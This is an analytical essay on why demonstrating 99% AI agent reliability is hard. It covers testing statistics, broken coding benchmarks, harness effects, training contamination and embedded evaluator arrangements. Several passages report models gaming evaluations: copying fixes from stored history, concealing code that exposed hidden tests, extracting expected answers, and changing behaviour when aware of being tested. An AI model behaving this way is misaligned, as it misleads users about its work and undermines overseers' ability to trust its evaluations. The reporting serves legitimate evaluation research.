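One failure in the test of 99% raises the number of attempts required from 300 to about 475. A model with a true success rate of 99% would complete 300 attempts without a failure only 5% of the time, compared with about 74% for a model at 99.9%. A developer therefore needs a model considerably better than 99% to demonstrate a 99% success rate with a test of this size.

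METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of them. A model that passed all 31 on one attempt each could still have a failure rate of about 9%. Even a perfect score across all 228 tasks would be consistent with a failure rate of 1.3%.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't solve this. Six attempts at each of the 31 long tasks make 186 attempts, but attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian report that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if attempts had been independent, with the success rates that METR's type of curve predicts from task length. Because 300 successful attempts at one task show only that the model is reliable on that task, a tester needs about 300 different jobs, chosen to represent the whole class, to show that it is 99% reliable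 on eight-hour software jobs in general.

If a professional completed each of those jobs once, at eight hours apiece, measuring the human times alone would take 2,400 hours. For 99.9%, it would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 working years. METR says it doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks. Current models reach 99% only on very short tasks, so METR would also have to design tasks so short that human times are hard to measure.

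### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants faced the same problem with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight software that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Testing one copy for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years, and testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century. They concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish such a rate. Statistical models that project how reliability grows as engineers remove faults didn't solve the problem, because checking the projections would require the same amount of testing.

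Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked how confident someone should be after watching a system run for a time T without failing, if that is all they know about it. Starting from a flat prior over possible failure rates, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

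T / (T + t)

After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand without one is only one half. For 99% confidence in the next thousand hours, the system would first have to run for 99,000 hours without failing. Other evidence, such as a simple design or a good record for similar systems, can raise confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

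Despite these arguments, a company could still show that an AI agent succeeds 99% of the time on short tasks with an automatic checker, since it could run 3,000 of them in a day. Testing becomes impractical for long jobs, for jobs where only an expert can judge the result, and for the 99.999% success rate that Rabanser and colleagues mention for high-stakes work without human review. The count also applies to only one version of a system. If a developer replaces the model or changes the harness after 2,000 clean attempts, those attempts don't directly measure the new system, and the leading companies replace their models every few months.

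### Reasons to expect the trend to reach 99%

METR is optimistic that the true horizons at higher success rates will grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at very similar rates. The growth rate does seem robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, added the uncertainty in human task times to METR's calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at four months per doubling, that would move any forecast date by only about five months.

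If METR is right, 99% reliability is still possible even on the less favourable curves, though it would come years later. But the similarity between the 50% and 80% results is limited evidence about 99%. Going from 50% to 80% removes three of every five failures, while going from 80% to 99% removes 19 of every 20. The failures that remain at 80% could also have different causes from those already removed.

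Better error recovery could speed up the trend. METR's original paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. In the earlier example of a 50-step job with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, an agent that corrected 90% of its mistakes would succeed 95% of the time instead of 60%, and one that corrected 98% would succeed 99% of the time. This improvement would also change the shape of the agent's success curve, making the lags in the Opus 4.5 table too long.

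Developers could also have a second model check the work. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the checker catches nine of every ten failures, only 1% of jobs end in an undetected failure. Someone still has to redo the rejected work, but a company could offer a 99% reliable service before its model reaches that level alone.

### Reasons to doubt it

Checking works this well only if the checker's errors are independent of the agent's. Suppose instead that half of the agent's failures come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares. The checker catches none of those and nine-tenths of the rest, so 5.5% of all jobs still fail unnoticed. Two models that learned from similar text, or from each other's outputs, could easily share misunderstandings.

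Butler and Finelli raised this objection against an older form of redundancy, in which several teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli added that a developer can't assume independence, and that showing it at very low failure rates takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

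Rare situations are a separate problem. Suppose that 1% of jobs contain something the model can't handle, such as an unusual file format or a customer with two accounts. The 50% and 80% horizons could keep doubling for years without any sign of this, but the model's success rate would never pass 99%. RL would have few successes to reward on those jobs. A suite of 31 long tasks would have a 73% chance of containing no such case.

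METR's tasks may also be unusually forgiving. METR acknowledges, and Witkin emphasizes in *Against the METR graph*, that very few of them penalize a single mistake. An agent that breaks a test program can repair it and still pass, but an agent that deletes a customer's data can't undo the damage. A 99% success rate on METR's tasks could therefore correspond to a lower rate in jobs where some errors are irreversible. Witkin also argues that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, which is too strong given how well task length predicts success within the suite.

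Naam objects that horizons are much shorter in real work. Using figures published by OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI, he puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates for current models based on METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap probably comes from how the human times are measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it well might work up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave the METR-based estimates three or four times as long as Naam's.

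A shorter 80% horizon would also mean a shorter 99% horizon. If the 16-minute estimate of the 80% horizon is right and success rises on shorter tasks as it did on the logistic curve for Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon for this work is about 4 seconds. If the failure rate is constant instead, it is about 43 seconds.

METR's November update tested some work for which even a 50% horizon may be hard to define. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability measures, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Developers have found RL harder to apply to such work because nobody can check the results automatically. For the same reason, a tester would struggle to collect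 even the 300 clean successes that 99% requires.

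## What distorts benchmark scores seen from outside

A run of 300 successes shows 99% reliability only if the test marks every attempt correctly, and benchmarks often don't. A two-point error hardly matters for a model that scores 60%, but it is twice the difference between 98% and 99%. Errors can lower or raise scores, so a score can look right because two errors cancel.

### One model in two harnesses

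ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model has to work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9%.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
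| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and, when the conversation gets long, replaces the earlier part with a condensed version (compaction).

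OpenAI had already measured the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

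Astra's two headline scores come from different effort settings. With the same setting in both harnesses, the gap between them is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. The standard harness is the fairer way to compare companies, but it underestimates what a customer gets from OpenAI's own software. The benchmark measures how efficiently a model uses actions compared with a human baseline, not how often it succeeds, so Astra's 99.9% doesn't mean it would win 999 of 1,000 repeated games.

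Outsiders can measure harness effects because OpenAI offers both settings through its API. They can also check their setup against a published result. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes reproducing OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 scores in OpenAI's coding agent. CAIS also found and fixed faults in the testing software it was using. But without OpenAI's help, outsiders can't read the reasoning that the harness preserves, so they can see that preserving it helps but not what the model remembered.

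### Tests that mark correct answers wrong

Suppose a test rejects a fraction a of correct answers and accepts a fraction b of wrong ones. A model with a true success rate of p then has an expected score of

score = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

If a is 2% and b is zero, a perfect model scores 98% and a 99% reliable one scores 97%. Such a test can't confirm that any model is 99% reliable.

Popular coding tests have error rates much higher than 2%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole test. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail the task didn't mention. One set of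 tests imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function another name. Another task describes one fault, but its tests check the fixes for three.

Because OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, it was likely to find overly strict tests and miss overly lenient ones. Its later audit of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, found both kinds. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a final human check, judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate panel of engineers judged 34.1% broken. These totals include tasks whose tests are so incomplete that a partial fix can pass (4.1% and 9.4% of the benchmark). Subtracting those leaves 23% to 25% of tasks on which a good solution might fail. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reports an individual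 programmer's audit of the full set, gives a fairly close estimate of 15% to 24% unsolvable.

An outsider can't correct a score just by subtracting the broken tasks. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, treats the remaining 70% or so as a ceiling on meaningful scores, but the best models had already reached 80.3%, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. They may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed the hidden requirements or seen the solutions before.

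Reading the failures works better, and it takes less time as models improve, since a model that scores 97% on 500 tasks has only 15 failures to check. Checking failures alone can only raise the score, so a fair audit also needs a sample of the 485 passes. Outsiders can do all of this with their own runs and the benchmark's tests.

### Problems the model has seen before

SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public code that many developers train on. To check whether models had seen the problems in training, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on every problem. GPT-5 had the reference solution and up to 15 turns to try different prompts that might get the other model to reproduce details from memory. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and a second check screened out cases where GPT-5's prompts had revealed too much.

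All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for at least some problems. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini output the changed line of code when given only a problem's identifier.

A model that recites a solution has almost certainly seen it, but it may also have learned from solutions it doesn't recite. OpenAI found evidence that models pass more often when they have had this exposure, but didn't estimate how many points it adds. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's chain of thought showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Exposure therefore raised the score on some problems whose flaws should have lowered it.

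Evaluators can mostly keep test problems out of a model's training data by writing new ones and keeping them hidden. They still have to send the problems to the company's servers to test a closed model, so they depend on the company's promise not to train on them. Only the company can search its training data for copies of public benchmark problems.

### Cheating during the test

An agent can also look up the answer while it works. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' stored history. According to Hyrax, Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting retrieved the fix from the history or the web in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1%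 to 73.0%.

The retrieved solutions accounted for about 55 points of the original score (0.63 × 87.1), but the score fell by only 14 points. If the other solutions were unaffected, the model could solve about three-quarters of the problems whose solutions it had copied without copying them. Marking every copied solution as a failure would have given a score of 32%, less than half of what the model achieved without copying.

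METR faced this choice when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in June. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) reports three results.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
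|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Discarding the attempts isn't neutral either, because it left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR relied on none of the three values and judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

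How to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone forecasting what models will be able to do should care whether Sol could have solved the tasks honestly. For a user who asked for a working program, one that only fools the tests is a failure, whether or not the model could have written a working one. If a model cheats on 2% of such jobs, it can't be 99% reliable for that user.

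Evaluators can seal the test environment and read the transcripts of their own runs. Intent is easier to detect with the raw chain of thought, which OpenAI gave METR for this evaluation. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on non-public information.

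### When the model knows it is a test

When Meta launched Muse Spark, it reported that the evaluation group Apollo Research had tested a near-final version and found the highest rate of test awareness it had seen in any model. The model often identified a scenario as a trap and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it. Meta's follow-up found early signs that this awareness changed the model's behaviour in a small subset of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. Meta did not consider this a reason to delay the release.

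Researchers can count only the test awareness they can detect, usually in what the model writes. A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave as it would have anyway. Apollo's and Meta's results concern alignment, so they don't show how much awareness changes scores in mathematics or programming. Awareness probably makes models look better aligned than they are, but it could raise or lower scores on tests of ability, since a model might try harder or deliberately hold back.

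METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of being tested. It warns that if future models show less visible misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection, and that outsiders can't rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems. Evaluators can make their tests look more like ordinary work, but to check whether this has worked, they need to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, and the company holds the records of real use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists test awareness among its reasons for placing evaluators inside the laboratories, instead of having them test only the final version shortly before release.

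### Selected scores and changing models

Even accurate scores can mislead when the wrong ones are compared. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison on ARC-AGI-3 between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW's own launch coverage had also used. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the standard one. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

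Reporting only the best of several settings also inflates scores. Suppose a model's true success rate is 97% at each of six effort settings, and a company tests each setting once on 100 equally hard tasks. Each run has about a 19% chance of scoring 99% or more, and the chance that at least one of the six reaches that score is about 73%. A company that published only its best run would therefore probably report 99% or more for a model with a true success rate of 97%. ARC Prize guards against some of this distortion by labelling the harness for every result and publishing replays of the games.

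Companies also choose when to question a benchmark. OpenAI investigated ARC-AGI-3 after Sol scored badly, and SWE-bench Verified after progress had slowed. Its criticisms are sound, but a company has less reason to look for errors that raise its own models' scores. To its credit, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro after scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and then stopped recommending the benchmark.

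The model behind a product name can change too, as GPT-4o did when OpenAI moved the model's knowledge cut-off. An outsider can repeat a fixed set of tasks at intervals and record the date and version, but small changes in reliability are hard to detect. A tester needs about 2,300 independent attempts on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. A company could remove most of the doubt by keeping old versions available and announcing every change.

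### What the embedded evaluators have been given

Outside evaluators had some inside access before the summer's security incidents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and answered questions about unpublished matters. In September, Anthropic promised to go further by placing independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this with "employee-like access".

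By late November, the two companies had agreed to the following arrangements, among others.

| Evaluator | Company | What it gets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | company hardware, office space and internal systems for six staff | no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | review of the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | needs approval to publish |
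| METR | OpenAI | samples of saved versions, attempts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest RL run | narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | four months for six staff, with RL results, rewards, available reasoning and intermediate versions | agreed questions, models and periods; approved employees only |
| Transluce | OpenAI | six weeks on site to review internal alignment tests | approved models, documents and researchers only |
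| Goodfire | OpenAI | analysis of models' internal workings during training | mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less access so far.

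OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is closer to this section's subject, because it describes plans to check how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and cheating.

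Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, points to OpenAI's control over whom some assessors may interview (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied in the same report that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that their access falls short of what Altman promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

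METR's agreement with OpenAI is the most promising agreement for learning how success rises with RL. If the sample includes repeated attempts at the same tasks, METR could plot pass^k over the course of the run. But the agreement is about misaligned behaviour, and the announced terms don't commit either side to publishing such a curve. Anthropic says it considers compute and training information too commercially sensitive to publish.
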